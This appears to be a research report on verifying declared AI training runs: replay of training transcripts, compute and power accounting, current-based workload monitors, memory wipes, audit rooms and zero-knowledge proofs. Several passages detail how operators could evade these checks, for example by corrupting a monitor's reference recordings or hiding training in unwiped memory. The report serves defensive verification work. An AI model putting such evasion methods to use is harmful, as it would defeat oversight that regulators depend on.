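If a cheat adds data to every segment, all the weight changes are larger than they should be and none stands out. Replaying a few segments chosen at random would expose this. A cheat might also add data and leave out the same amount so that the weight change looks normal. The test for missing data is meant to catch this. Choi and colleagues warn that other combinations of these methods might defeat their checks.

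These experiments used models that are very small by current standards. In the 70-million-weight model, the memorisation effect was also weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate was low. Nobody has established the detection limits for a frontier run.

Choi and colleagues' memorisation test later failed, in at least one setting, to catch the attacker in *OVIG* who altered chosen answers through small changes to the gradients. The test is vulnerable because a model can train on all the declared data and remember it normally while the attacker adds something to each update. The gradient test in *OVIG* is also limited, since it covers only cheating that shows up in the gradients and not attacks on the optimizer state.

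### Code that only looks like training

The inspected party also supplies the training program and could write it to deceive the verifier. Baker and colleagues describe a program that hides precomputed weights in its "data" and copies them into the model instead of calculating an update. Replaying this program always produces the declared weights. A program could also contain a second, safer model that answers only safety-related questions.

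Baker and colleagues' main defence is to require every training program to have the structure of gradient descent:

new weights = old weights + u(gradients so far)

Here u is the update rule, which covers the common optimizers. Each gradient must be the true gradient of the loss for the current batch at the current weights. The inspector runs the parts of the program separately and gives each part only the inputs it needs. It can limit the update rule to, say, 10,000 characters of code, and replace the developer's gradient calculation with one it knows is correct. A cheating developer would then have to hide the trick in the code that calculates the model's outputs and loss, so the inspector can examine that code most closely.

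This is easier than proving that a program contains no hidden behaviour, because the inspector only has to detect behaviour that occurs on the declared data. But fast training software does not divide neatly into these parts, so Baker and colleagues expect that developers may have to submit two versions, one arranged for inspection and one that ran at full speed. The inspector would then check that the two produce similar results. Because the versions may round differently, this comparison could require a tolerance again even if the replay is exact. Baker and colleagues propose this defence but report no experiments with it.

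### Padded claims and limits on forging

A developer might also claim to have done more computing than it did. If the declared work appears to keep all its chips busy, the inspector may not look for another run on the same chips. Leaving out data is one way to do this, and Baker and colleagues describe three others:

- The developer declares the same work several times. The inspector can look for near-duplicates and require them to be rare.
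- The program contains calculations that affect nothing, and the developer skips them in the real run. The inspector can examine the code, or check whether the model is as good as its declared computing should have made it. Baker and colleagues consider this the hardest of the three to catch, and the usual relationship between computing and performance is imprecise.
- The developer declares answers from a large model that it could have predicted with much less computing. The inspector can require the model's intermediate values to be reproducible as well as its answers.

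If the inspector can account for nearly all of the developer's computing, the developer also has little left for producing a forgery. Baker and colleagues suggest that this could bring the problem closer to the one proof-of-learning was designed to solve, in which the forger has less computing than the original run used. This limit would help against a forger who has to search through huge numbers of datasets or seeds. But it would not have stopped Fang and colleagues' spoofs, which needed almost no computing.

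### Tests the forger has not seen

The efficient protocols in these papers have no proof of security against a forger who knows the true transcript. Choi and colleagues call their tests an opening proposal. Baker and colleagues do not know which combination of rules would be enough. Shavit says only that a second valid transcript would plausibly be very hard to find. Arun and colleagues are more sceptical and suggest that such methods may suit only low-value work.

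Cryptographic proofs would give a stronger guarantee, but they are far too slow. Arun and colleagues cite work in which proving one training step took about 15 minutes for a model with 125 million weights. At that rate, proving the 18,000 steps of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run would take about six months. Such a proof would establish only faithfulness, so the company in the opening example could still prove all ten of its declared days.

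Inspectors who cannot prove that forgery is impossible may be able to deter it by keeping some tests secret until the inspected party has committed to its transcript, as Shavit suggests. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors could store programs securely and re-examine them when better methods exist. A forged transcript would then have to pass both the secret tests and any developed later.

The history of proof-of-learning gives this argument some support. Choi and colleagues say their 2023 methods catch all the attacks then known from the proof-of-learning literature. If so, someone who had committed to one of the 2021 spoofs could have been caught two years later. However, an attack like the one in *OVIG* could have gone undetected by those newer tests for another three years.

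If a forger expects a 10% chance each year that someone will develop a test that exposes its transcript, it should expect a 41% chance of exposure within five years and 65% within ten. At 41%, cheating is unattractive if the loss from exposure is more than about 1.4 times the gain from success. The records would have to survive that long, but storing checkpoints costs little compared with the chips that produced them.

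Secret tests have several drawbacks:

- The inspected party will want to read any program that handles its weights, to make sure that the program does not leak them. Baker and colleagues think the same technology that protects the developer's secrets could protect the inspector's tests, but it would have to work for both sides.
- Outside researchers cannot look for mistakes in a secret test. The inspector can measure the false-alarm rate on its own honest runs, but another developer may train models differently.
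- A capable state can try its forgery against every test its own researchers can think of. The inspector's secret tests help only if they include something those researchers missed.
- If a test suggests that a segment is unfaithful, the inspector can replay the segment to confirm it. If the transcript is faithful but not unique, the replay will match, and the inspector will have only the result of a test that it may not want to reveal.

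The threat of later exposure probably works best against a company that expects to be under the same regulator in ten years and could still face heavy penalties. It is much weaker against a state that wants a two-year lead in cyberweapons, because the state may have gained that lead before anyone develops a test that exposes the false transcript.

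## Computing that was never declared

Even if every declared run passes replay, a company could train a forbidden model on the same chips between declared jobs, or in a building the inspector doesn't know about. The company wouldn't declare that run, so the inspector would have nothing to replay.

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four claims, all of which an inspector must confirm before concluding that a party has complied.

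| Claim to confirm | Violation it would rule out | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The declared work happened as described | A false transcript | Replay |
| The declared work follows the rules | An honest transcript that includes banned data | Searches of the data, tests of the model |
| Known clusters did no undeclared work | Secret training between declared jobs | Compute accounting, network taps |
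| There are no unknown clusters | A secret data centre | Chip registries, intelligence, whistleblowers |

A cheat needs to defeat only one of these checks and will probably choose the weakest. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the whole scheme's chance of detection as roughly that of its weakest check. If an inspector would catch 95% of false transcripts but only 10% of undeclared runs, improving the replay would barely raise the overall chance of detection. A cheat might also split a forbidden run evenly between declared chips and a secret building, so they suggest setting the threshold for each check at half the overall limit.

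### Adding up the work

Compute accounting compares how much computing the chips did with how much the declared jobs needed. Replay helps establish how much the jobs needed, because it confirms that the declared work is real and lets the inspector count its operations and measure how much time and energy it takes. To establish how much computing the chips did, the inspector needs evidence from the data centre, such as power readings or traffic hashes from taps like those Cankaya and colleagues designed.

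The simplest method counts chip-hours:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. Baker and colleagues say it can range from below 1% to about 90%. At 40% utilisation, a declared run of 10²⁶ FLOP accounts for about 69 million H100 hours. If the developer secretly achieved 44%, the run took only 63 million hours, leaving 6 million for undeclared work. The inspector can prevent this by assuming a high utilisation, but an honest developer with slower software would then have hours it couldn't explain. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such developers speed up their software.

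A data centre that runs 100,000 H100s for 100 days at a third of their peak speed performs about 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the inspector knows that total only to within 5%, a run of 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP could be hidden within the margin of error. That is above the European Union's threshold for systemic risk and about 46 times the compute used for GPT-3.

| Uncertainty in the total | Hidden run that fits (FLOP) | Equivalent number of GPT-3 runs | Time on the whole cluster |
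|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.9 × 10²⁵ | 92 | 10 days |
| 5% | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 46 | 5 days |
| 1% | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | 9 | 1 day |
| 0.1% | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1 | 2.4 hours |

The gap could be twice as large in practice. An inspector whose measurements may be 5% too high has to overlook discrepancies of that size, or it will accuse honest operators. If the measurements happen to be 5% too low, a dishonest operator can hide another 5%. A hidden run can also pause and resume, so a 5% gap gives it the equivalent of 18 days on the whole cluster each year.

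### What a power meter can rule out

The inspector could instead estimate the number of operations from the electricity the chips use. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* calculates how much hidden work this method would miss. The energy limit is

hidden operations ≤ (D × (r_high − r_low) + E) / r_hidden

- D is the number of declared operations.
- r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest energy that a declared operation might take.
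- E is the uncertainty in the energy used for everything except arithmetic.
- r_hidden is the lowest energy that a hidden operation might take.

On an Nvidia A100, a 16-bit operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the numbers being processed. Multiplying zeros, for example, takes less energy because it switches fewer transistors. An operator who declares a trillion of these operations can therefore plausibly claim that they used 2.19 joules. If they actually used 1.10 joules, the remaining 1.09 joules could power about two trillion hidden 8-bit operations at 0.51 picojoules each.

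The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. With both limits, the meter could still miss hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's capacity in the worst case. The figure can exceed 1 because it is relative to the chip's capacity for 16-bit operations, and the chip can do 8-bit operations twice as fast. The bound is pessimistic, but in a test, a disguised workload hid 0.41 of the chip's capacity.

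Re-executing the declared work narrows the range between r_high and r_low, because the inspector can measure on its own chip how much energy the work takes. This lowers the bound to 0.34 if the inspector also knows the clock speed of the original chip, but otherwise the bound stays at about 1. Clock speed matters because higher speeds go with higher voltages, at which chips use more energy per operation. No inspector can yet monitor the clock reliably from outside.

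The lowest bound in the paper, 0.059, also requires the hidden work to resemble the calculations of a real language model, which take about five times as much energy per operation as multiplying zeros. The bound is a share of the chip's peak capacity, so it can't be compared directly with the 5% in the worked example. For chips that run at a third of their peak, hidden work could reach about 14% of the declared work under the same formula. The measurements come from individual A100s, and nobody has extended the formula to a whole data centre.

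### Recognising undeclared work from the current

Different kinds of work also make a chip's electricity use rise and fall in different patterns. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested whether these patterns could reveal training on a chip declared to be answering prompts or idle. A coil clamped to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 recorded 23.4 hours of current. Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to recordings of the declared work, so that the model would flag any current that didn't match them.

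The operator tried to hide training in five ways: alternating it with inference (running a finished model to answer prompts), running both at once, varying the timing of training steps, padding them, and lowering the chip's power limit. The monitor divided the recording into five-second windows and flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, whichever method the operator used. It raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows looked unfamiliar. In a day-long test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between stretches of inference, with a median delay of three seconds. The shortest episodes lasted about five seconds.

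The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, monitors on 100,000 chips would raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour, although one alarm is too few to establish a rate. The monitor also stayed in alarm almost continuously during work unrelated to AI. An alarm therefore shows that the chip was doing something undeclared, which may not be training.

The method depends on reference recordings that the inspector makes while the operator controls the chip. Kimpson used some recordings to fit the model and another 28 minutes of them to set the alarm threshold so that 5% of windows of honest work would exceed it. Adding 90 seconds of training to those 28 minutes raised the threshold so far that the monitor missed every window of one disguised run. The monitor raised no extra alarms on honest work, so the inspector would have had no sign of a problem.

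An inspector could test the monitor by running known training on the chip, but the test run has to resemble the disguised training that the inspector wants to catch. A test with undisguised training would have been misleading here, because the monitor still flagged over 99% of it. It would also be safer to watch the operator make the reference recordings, and to repeat them on several days. In one check, a monitor using a short reference from a single day flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days.

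Kimpson tested a model with only 168 million weights on one chip, and none of the disguises were adapted to the monitor. The declared work also included no training. If an operator honestly declares some training, the reference has to include it, which might keep the monitor from detecting hidden training, as a corrupted recording would. The method therefore seems best suited to chips declared for inference only.

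### Wiping memory between jobs

A hidden run that uses short gaps has to store its weights between them. If the operator had to wipe all the cluster's memory regularly and could then reload only files it had already committed to, the hidden run would keep losing its progress. Network taps could record any attempt to send the weights out and bring them back.

The inspector needs proof of the wipe without having to trust the operator's machines. samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, describes how the engineering firm Amodo Design does this:

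1. The inspector sends the machine a random starting value.
2. The machine uses it to calculate a long series of numbers and fills its memory with them, overwriting what was there.
3. The inspector asks for the numbers at randomly chosen locations and allows about a millisecond for each answer.

Each number depends on a chain of earlier ones. A machine that kept other data in its memory would be missing some of the numbers, and it couldn't recalculate them within a millisecond. The operator has to wipe all the connected devices at once, because otherwise it could move the data between them.

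Amodo Design first tried this on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, and wiped over 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of memory as well as an attached disk. samdorey estimates from later tests with an H200 system that wiping one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips would take about 43 minutes without its disks and over 24 hours with them. Disks are the bottleneck because their write speed falls sharply once a fast cache fills. The test disk was advertised at 4,000 megabytes per second but averaged about 170 over a full terabyte.

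A daily wipe of 43 minutes would use 3% of the chips' time, which an operator might accept if its disks were outside the trays. Amodo Design has not yet worked out how to arrange a data centre that way, or how to wipe the memory in network switches.

Some memory will also stay unwiped because the wiping software needs space. samdorey expects this to be less than a gigabyte per system. That is too little for a large model, but about 14,000 systems with a gigabyte each could together hold the 14-terabyte checkpoint of a trillion-weight model.

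Amodo Design is also building a pilot system that re-executes work from a rack of H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. A second company, Lucid Computing, runs racks of H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes the results, including failures. Independent attacks like these could show whether the methods work against operators who adapt to them.

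### Telling whether a program is training

An agreement might let some data centres run finished models but forbid them to train new ones. Replay can confirm that a declared program ran, but the inspector still has to decide whether the program trains a model. Ordinary training code is easy to recognise because it calculates gradients and updates weights. A cheat could disguise that code or invent a new training method. Rice's theorem, a result from the theory of computation, shows that no procedure can classify every possible program correctly.

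One solution is to allow only programs and weights that the inspector has approved. The developer would then have to show its software to the inspector and wait for approval whenever it changed something.

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (Reuter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test in which the operator has to show that its work divides into small, separate units, each with limited input, output and computation. The test doesn't require the developer to reveal confidential information. Inference divides easily because a model can answer one user's prompt without access to its answers to other users. Training is harder to divide, since each step needs the weights that the previous step produced.

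Suppose each unit may take in a fixed, committed model and 10 megabytes of other data, which is plenty for a long prompt. Continuing to train a model with a trillion weights would require passing 14 terabytes of weights and optimizer state between units, 1.4 million times the limit. Redoing all the training within a single unit would avoid this transfer but break the limit on computing. A 10,000-token answer from such a model takes about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, and a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes 500 million times as much. Reuter and colleagues argue that even a training method designed to evade the test could not get a frontier run through it.

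Reinforcement learning could still be a problem, because generating rollouts is inference and can take several times as much computing as updating the weights. An operator could cheat by generating rollouts in a data centre that passes the test and updating the weights on a much smaller secret cluster. The operator would have to keep bringing new weights back into the data centre, so the inspector should limit how often the committed model may be replaced. The limit on input also has to be low enough to prevent anyone from sending in a series of small weight updates disguised as prompts.

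### Chips outside the declared sites

All these checks require the inspector to know where the chips are. A registry of every chip's owner and location would help. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors track random samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed, using site visits, cameras and identifiers that are hard to forge.

The sampling formula for false segments also works for missing chips. The hidden run in the 5% example needs 5,000 chips for 100 days. If an owner had secretly moved 5,000 out of 10 million registered chips, the inspector would have to inspect about 6,000 chips for a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If each inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, as Shavit guesses, this would take six inspectors a year.

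An inspector cannot use a registry to find chips that were never entered in it. Owners bought millions of chips before any registry existed, and a state with its own chip factories could leave some of their output off the list. The inspector would therefore have to monitor the factories too. Chips could also be designed to stop working without regular permission from the inspector, even if the inspector did not know which building they were in. But this requires chips that a state cannot tamper with, and Baker and colleagues say designers still face major technical problems in making them.

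Satellite images can help find large data centres, but a state could build one underground, underwater or inside what looks like another kind of facility. It could also spread the training over many small sites. Each of these plans involves more people who might reveal it. Only a few companies have built data centres underwater, for example, so whistleblower programmes could include their staff. A state may still be able to keep such a project to a small group of trusted people.

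Nuclear inspectors face the same difficulty. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, and inspectors looking for a secret AI data centre would probably depend on those agencies too.

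## Keeping weights, data and methods secret during inspection

An inspector can only replay a segment with the files that the original training used, and these are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Between them, the checkpoint, batches, code and settings can expose:

- **Weights.** Anyone with a copy can run the model, or train away its safeguards, without paying for the training.
- **Data.** The batches show what text the developer bought, collected or generated, and in what proportions it mixed them.
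- **Code.** Fast kernels and the software that coordinates thousands of chips can take a team years to write.
- **User records.** Some developers train on real conversations, and an inspector who checks an AI service has to handle its customers' prompts.
- **Ideas.** A better update rule or learning-rate schedule may fit into a few lines, so one look is enough to copy it.

The danger also depends on who conducts the inspection. A regulator's contractor might later work for a competitor. A rival state might pass the weights to its army. An international body employs people from many states. Whoever builds the inspection equipment could hide a transmitter in it.

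Hashes hide the files, but the inspector may need some facts about them. Shavit expects that the inspected party may have to disclose the distance between neighbouring checkpoints so the inspector can decide which segments to replay. A short cryptographic proof could confirm the distance without revealing either checkpoint.

### Why both sides distrust one machine

The inspector has to trust the machine's answer, but a machine built by the inspected party might report a false match. The inspected party has to trust that nothing except the answer leaves the machine, and one built by the inspector might store the weights or send them out.

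Nuclear inspectors have faced this problem since the 1990s. They can identify a warhead by the radiation it gives off, but a full measurement would reveal details of its design. A device called an information barrier takes the measurement, compares it with agreed values and shows only a green or a red light. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later built prototypes.

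These projects showed that a device could reduce a secret measurement to a single light, but they did not find a way to convince both sides that the device worked as claimed. The host worries that a hidden memory could store the measurement, and the inspector worries that a hidden switch could turn the light green regardless of the measurement. Once one side has examined the device alone, the other can no longer be sure that nobody has altered it. Cankaya quotes a review that found no accepted way to prove that an electronic system has no vulnerabilities.

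Replay makes the problem harder than it is in warhead inspection, because it needs hundreds or thousands of the world's most complex chips instead of a detector and a simple processor. But a file, unlike a warhead, can be hashed to show that it is the one the party committed to. Two machines from different suppliers can then repeat the same calculation and compare answers.

### A session on a trusted cluster

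Shavit assumes that the two sides can agree on a neutral cluster. A session would go like this:

1. From the hashes that the inspected party has already reported, the inspector chooses the segments to replay and a random sample of the data to search for violations.
2. The inspected party confirms that the cluster cannot communicate with the outside world and has no permanent storage.
3. The inspector enters the chosen hashes, and the inspected party enters the files. The cluster hashes the files and confirms that they match.
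4. The cluster replays the segments and reports only "passed" or "failed".
5. If the transcript passes, the cluster runs further programs to check the rules. For example, it can search the sampled data or test the final model on agreed benchmarks.

A third party that both sides trust could run the cluster, or the two sides could oversee it together. Shavit points to the US Census Bureau, which runs secure centres where researchers can work with sensitive records. The same clusters could let outside auditors study a company's models without taking the weights away.

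A national regulator and a company could probably set this up, since they can buy the same chips from a supplier they both accept. Rival states would again face the problem of the information barrier, because they would both have to trust the same chips.

### An audit room with two sets of machines

Cankaya's audit room avoids shared chips. It stands inside the inspected party's own facility, so the files never leave the building. Each side brings its own instructor and executor, the small trusted device and the larger untrusted cluster that divide a replay between them. An audit would go as follows:

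1. The inspector sends the chosen hashes into the room over a one-way fibre. The sending end has a laser but no detector, and the receiving end has a detector but no laser. The inspected party watches both ends through splitters and would see any light travelling the wrong way.
2. The inspected party brings in the matching files, and the instructors check them against the hashes.
3. Each instructor confirms that both sides have signed the program, and then has its executor run it.
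4. Each instructor reduces the result to a short answer in an agreed format. They release it only if their answers are identical.
5. The answer leaves through a relay that belongs to the inspected party. The relay turns the light into an electrical signal and back again, which removes anything hidden in the light, and sends the answer on at a random time or in a batch, so that the timing reveals nothing.
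6. A splitter returns a copy of the relayed answer to the inspector's device, which confirms that the relay has not changed it.

Cankaya suggests making the splitters and one-way links easy to swap, so that either side can take one to a laboratory without notice. The inspected party would presumably never let a computer that had held its files leave in the same way.

People could also carry secrets out. Cankaya proposes that the inspected party insist on inspection teams whose members come from diverse backgrounds and watch one another.

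Checking some rules requires judgement, such as deciding whether a document explains how to attack a power grid. Cankaya would have AI models read the files inside the room, so no foreign inspector sees them. But a model that has read the secrets could hide some of them in a long report, so its answer has to be very short. If the two sides disagree about banned files, the room could release only the hashes of those files.

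The inspector may also have secrets, such as tests it does not want a cheat to prepare for. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, mentions work by the organisation OpenMined on audits in which the developer does not share its model and the auditor does not share its test questions. Something like this would have to replace Cankaya's requirement that both sides sign every program before an inspector could use secret tests.

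### How much a leak could carry

Even from a sealed room, a rigged machine could send signals through the radio waves its chips give off or through its power use, which rises and falls with the work the chips do. Cankaya considers these the fastest hidden channels and recommends radio jamming and power-line filters. Cankaya estimates that physical isolation can reduce such leaks to kilobits per second for less than 1% of the cost of a data centre.

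At 1 kilobit per second, a model with a trillion weights of 8 bits each would take

10¹² × 8 bits / 1,000 bits per second = 8 × 10⁹ seconds

to leak, or about 250 years. Smaller secrets leak much faster.

| Secret | Assumed size | Time to leak at 1 kilobit per second |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and optimizer state | 14 terabytes | 3,500 years |
| Weights alone, at 8 bits each | 1 terabyte | 250 years |
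| Batches for 100 steps | 20 gigabytes | 5 years |
| Training code | 10 megabytes | 22 hours |
| A user's conversation | 40 kilobytes | 5 minutes |
| One page on a training method | 2,000 characters | 16 seconds |
| An update rule | 100 characters | Less than a second |

In the earlier example of a run on 100,000 chips, a cluster of 1,000 chips needs about 28 hours to replay 100 steps. In that time, a leak of 1 kilobit per second could carry 12.5 megabytes, which is enough for all the training code in the table. To keep the leak below 100 characters, the two sides would have to limit it to 0.008 bits per second. A limit on leaks therefore gives the ideas almost no protection, although it protects the weights very well.

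The official answers also reveal information, at most one bit for each "passed" or "failed", so 30 replays reveal at most 30 bits. That is harmless if the questions are fixed, but an inspector who could choose each question after seeing the previous answer might ask whether the learning rate is above one value, then another. Ten such answers would narrow the learning rate to about a thousandth of the original range. Someone could also deliberately trigger a technical fault to signal one bit, so Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance how many faults are acceptable.

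### Whose machine runs the replay

An inspector who supplies and trusts the replay server knows exactly which program ran. The inspected party then depends on the room's isolation to protect its secrets, including those that could leak in seconds.

If the inspected party supplies the server, its secrets stay on its own machines. The inspector needs only hashes of what enters and leaves the server, which a tap can provide. But the inspector can no longer be sure what happens inside. A party that trained on banned code but declared harmless text could keep the code in hidden storage on the server, train on it during the replay, and arrive at exactly the declared checkpoint. The 25 million tokens of undeclared code in one of Choi and colleagues' experiments would fit into 100 megabytes, less than the memory that might survive a wipe.

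The inspector could respond with the spot checks described earlier, in which it recalculates a few thousand numbers on its own small processor. If the banned text had replaced the declared batch, the early results would not follow from the declared inputs. The processor would hold only fragments of the weights and data, so even a complete leak from it would reveal far less than a leak from a full replay server. This seems a better starting point for rival states than a large server built by the inspector, though nobody has tested the combination.

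A trusted execution environment is a protected area on a chip that encrypts what it works on. The chip can also sign a statement about the software it has loaded, so that someone elsewhere can confirm that nobody has tampered with the code. Modern processors and some AI chips already have this feature. However, *AViD Workshop 2026* describes several limits:

- Both sides have to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, and the way they manage the encryption keys.
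- The chips offer little protection against skilled physical attacks, so they also need enclosures that block or record tampering.
- Current versions are generally impractical for large-scale training, or for running the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

A regulator that trusts Nvidia might accept these conditions for smaller models. A Chinese inspector of an American data centre would have to consider that Nvidia might give the operator a key for signing false statements. Chips designed for verification would take an estimated six to ten years to reach data centres, according to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026), which proposes a cryptographic alternative.

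| Method | What the inspector has to trust | What the inspected party has to trust | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector's replay server | Its own server | The isolation of the room | Design |
| Inspected party's replay server | Its own spot checks | Its own server | Design |
| Trusted execution environment | The chipmaker and its keys | The chipmaker and its keys | On sale, but not practical for the largest models |
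| Zero-knowledge proof | The proof system and a public program | The proof system | Prototypes for finished models, a design for full training runs |

*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) concludes that the technical tools for verifying an international agreement are not ready to deploy.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's answers

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a statement is true without learning anything else. For example, the inspected party could prove that it knows a set of weights with a particular hash, and that running them on a particular prompt gives a particular answer. It constructs the proof on its own machines, so the weights are never on the inspector's equipment, and the inspector checks the proof with a short calculation.

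These proofs have needed enormous amounts of computing. Shavit ruled them out for training in 2023 because they could not efficiently handle long series of updates to models with billions of weights. Two other kinds of cryptography let computers work on data they can't read, one by encrypting the data and the other by dividing it among several parties. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) notes that both add significant overhead to running a language model.

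Proofs now require much less computation, at least for running finished models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that lets a company commit to a model and then prove that it produced a particular answer. FlashProve is meant to reveal, for instance, when a service has secretly switched to a cheaper model. Anthropic also suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

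Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times. According to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*, a user could check the proofs on an ordinary device, but neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy the system. FlashProve covers only inference, so it can show which model answered a prompt but not how that model was trained.

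### Proving only a random sample

An overhead of 95 times would be impractical if a company had to prove every answer, but with random sampling it proves only the answers that the inspector picks afterwards. As with segments, checking 299 answers is enough for a 95% chance of catching a service that falsifies 1% of them.

Cankaya estimates that 200,000 GPUs handle about 17 billion requests a day. If each proof takes 95 times as much computing as the answer, proving a sample of 299 requests takes as much computing as answering about 28,000, or 0.0002% of the day's total. Even at a million times as much, the sample would add less than 2% to the day's computing.

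Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs using an older proof system could prove about 11,000 answers a day from a model with 13 billion weights. If every proof succeeded, the inspector could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the answers were false. Cankaya extrapolates that the same assurance for a model 100 times larger would take 1,000 GPUs, only 0.5% of the fleet.

There are several objections to this argument:

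- A model reads all the earlier text before it writes each token. If an overhead figure refers to processing a single token, proving one token at the end of a 10,000-token conversation could take 10,000 times as much. Cankaya's calculation avoids this by counting a pass over the whole request.
- A clean sample leaves room for small violations. Even 0.028% of 17 billion requests is almost five million a day.
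- The proof has to reproduce the chip's rounding, or an honest company's proof may fail. It may therefore need even more exact records than a replay does.
- Programmers can leave a gap in the rules that a proof has to satisfy, and the system will then accept proofs of false statements without any warning.

Sampling helps less with training, because a training step is a much larger unit than an answer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proofs would multiply the computing needed for training by about 500,000. At that rate, proving 30 of a run's 100,000 steps would take 150 times as much computing as the whole run, so a practical scheme also has to sample within each step.

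### A design for proving a training run

The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues does this, and also tries to prove the exact calculation the GPU performed. Proof systems normally work with whole numbers, whose sums are exact, so earlier methods first converted the model to a simpler number format and proved a slightly different calculation. The new design keeps the GPU's own formats and checks each multiplication, addition and rounding as a set of relations between whole numbers.

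The procedure has five steps:

1. Before training, the inspected party publishes a hash that covers the dataset, the starting weights and a private specification of the training step.
2. During training, the GPUs build hash trees for six sets of values in every layer at every step. Taps or special network cards hash the traffic between machines.
3. The inspector picks a training step and some random values within it.
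4. The inspected party loads the saved weights, runs the step again on its own GPUs, and feeds the intermediate values into a public checking program.
5. The program confirms that these values match the hash trees and that the sampled results follow from their inputs. It outputs a proof of about 200 kilobytes.

The program checks 4,605 random entries in each matrix. If 1% of the entries are false, the chance of missing all of them is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. The inspector learns the model's number of layers and rough size, but not its detailed structure.

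The scheme can also enforce a cap on compute. Each proof carries a running total:

operations so far = operations before this step + operations in this step

If the total goes above the declared limit, the inspected party cannot produce a valid proof. To look for undeclared data, the inspector opens randomly chosen batches and checks whether they belong to the committed dataset. If a developer trained on α times as much data as it declared, the chance of finding this with Q openings is

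P = 1 − α^(−Q)

Seven openings give a 99% chance of catching a developer that doubled its data. If the developer added only 0.1%, a 95% chance would require about 3,000 openings. Proofs protect secrets better than a replay does, but they make small amounts of banned data no easier to find.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the cost for a run like that of Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, assuming a $100 million training budget.

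| Item | Estimated cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making training repeatable | $1.6–8.2 million | Measured on a 7-billion-weight model with eight H100s |
| Hashing during training | $0.5–1.5 million | Estimate |
| About 10,600 proofs of varying depth | $326,000 | Estimate |

Together this comes to 2–10% of the budget, most of it for repeatable training, which an exact replay needs anyway. A proof covering all the layers of one step would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost $14,000. That is about 14 times the cost of the step itself, which averages $1,000 if the run has 100,000 steps. The saving over Baker and colleagues' estimate comes largely from checking a few thousand entries per matrix instead of all of them.

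Nobody has yet built the system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, if researchers make progress on several of 13 open problems at once. The main gaps are:

- **Kinds of training.** The design covers ordinary pre-training of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or runs spread over several data centres.
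- **Network records.** Nvidia's communication software does not arrange gradients on the cable in a fixed, documented way, so an inspector cannot yet match the hashed traffic to the declared values. The taps also miss traffic between GPUs in the same machine.
- **Speed.** Making the attention part of the gradient calculation repeatable slows that part by 23–82%. The target is less than 5%.
- **Rounding.** The cost estimate assumes that the chip rounds to the nearest value after every addition, which Nvidia's matrix units do not do. Each kind of chip therefore needs its own checking rules.
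- **Gradients.** Earlier systems have proved single steps of fine-tuning, with simplified arithmetic. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of the full gradient calculation for a language model in the number formats that GPUs use.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider the last of these the greatest risk, because a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the scheme. It may also take the fewest resources to investigate, since their first target is a model with only a million weights.

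## What a failed replay proves

A failed replay shows only that the inspector's result differs from the declared checkpoint. The inspected party may have trained on something it did not declare. But a chip in either side's cluster may have computed something incorrectly, an engineer may have updated a library without recording it, a log may lack an entry, or the inspector may have set up the replay wrongly. Any of these can change every weight by the end of the segment, so comparing the two checkpoints seldom reveals the cause. How strongly a failure suggests cheating depends on how often honestly declared segments fail.

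### False alarms

Suppose an inspector replays 3,000 segments a year and 0.1% of honest segments fail. That gives about three false alarms a year. Suppose also that one segment in 10,000 is false and that false segments always fail. The inspector would then find 0.3 false segments a year, so the chance that a given failure comes from cheating is

0.3 / (0.3 + 3) = 9%

| Share of segments that are false | 1% of honest segments fail | 0.1% fail | 0.01% fail |
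|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9% | 50% |

*Chance that a given failure comes from cheating*

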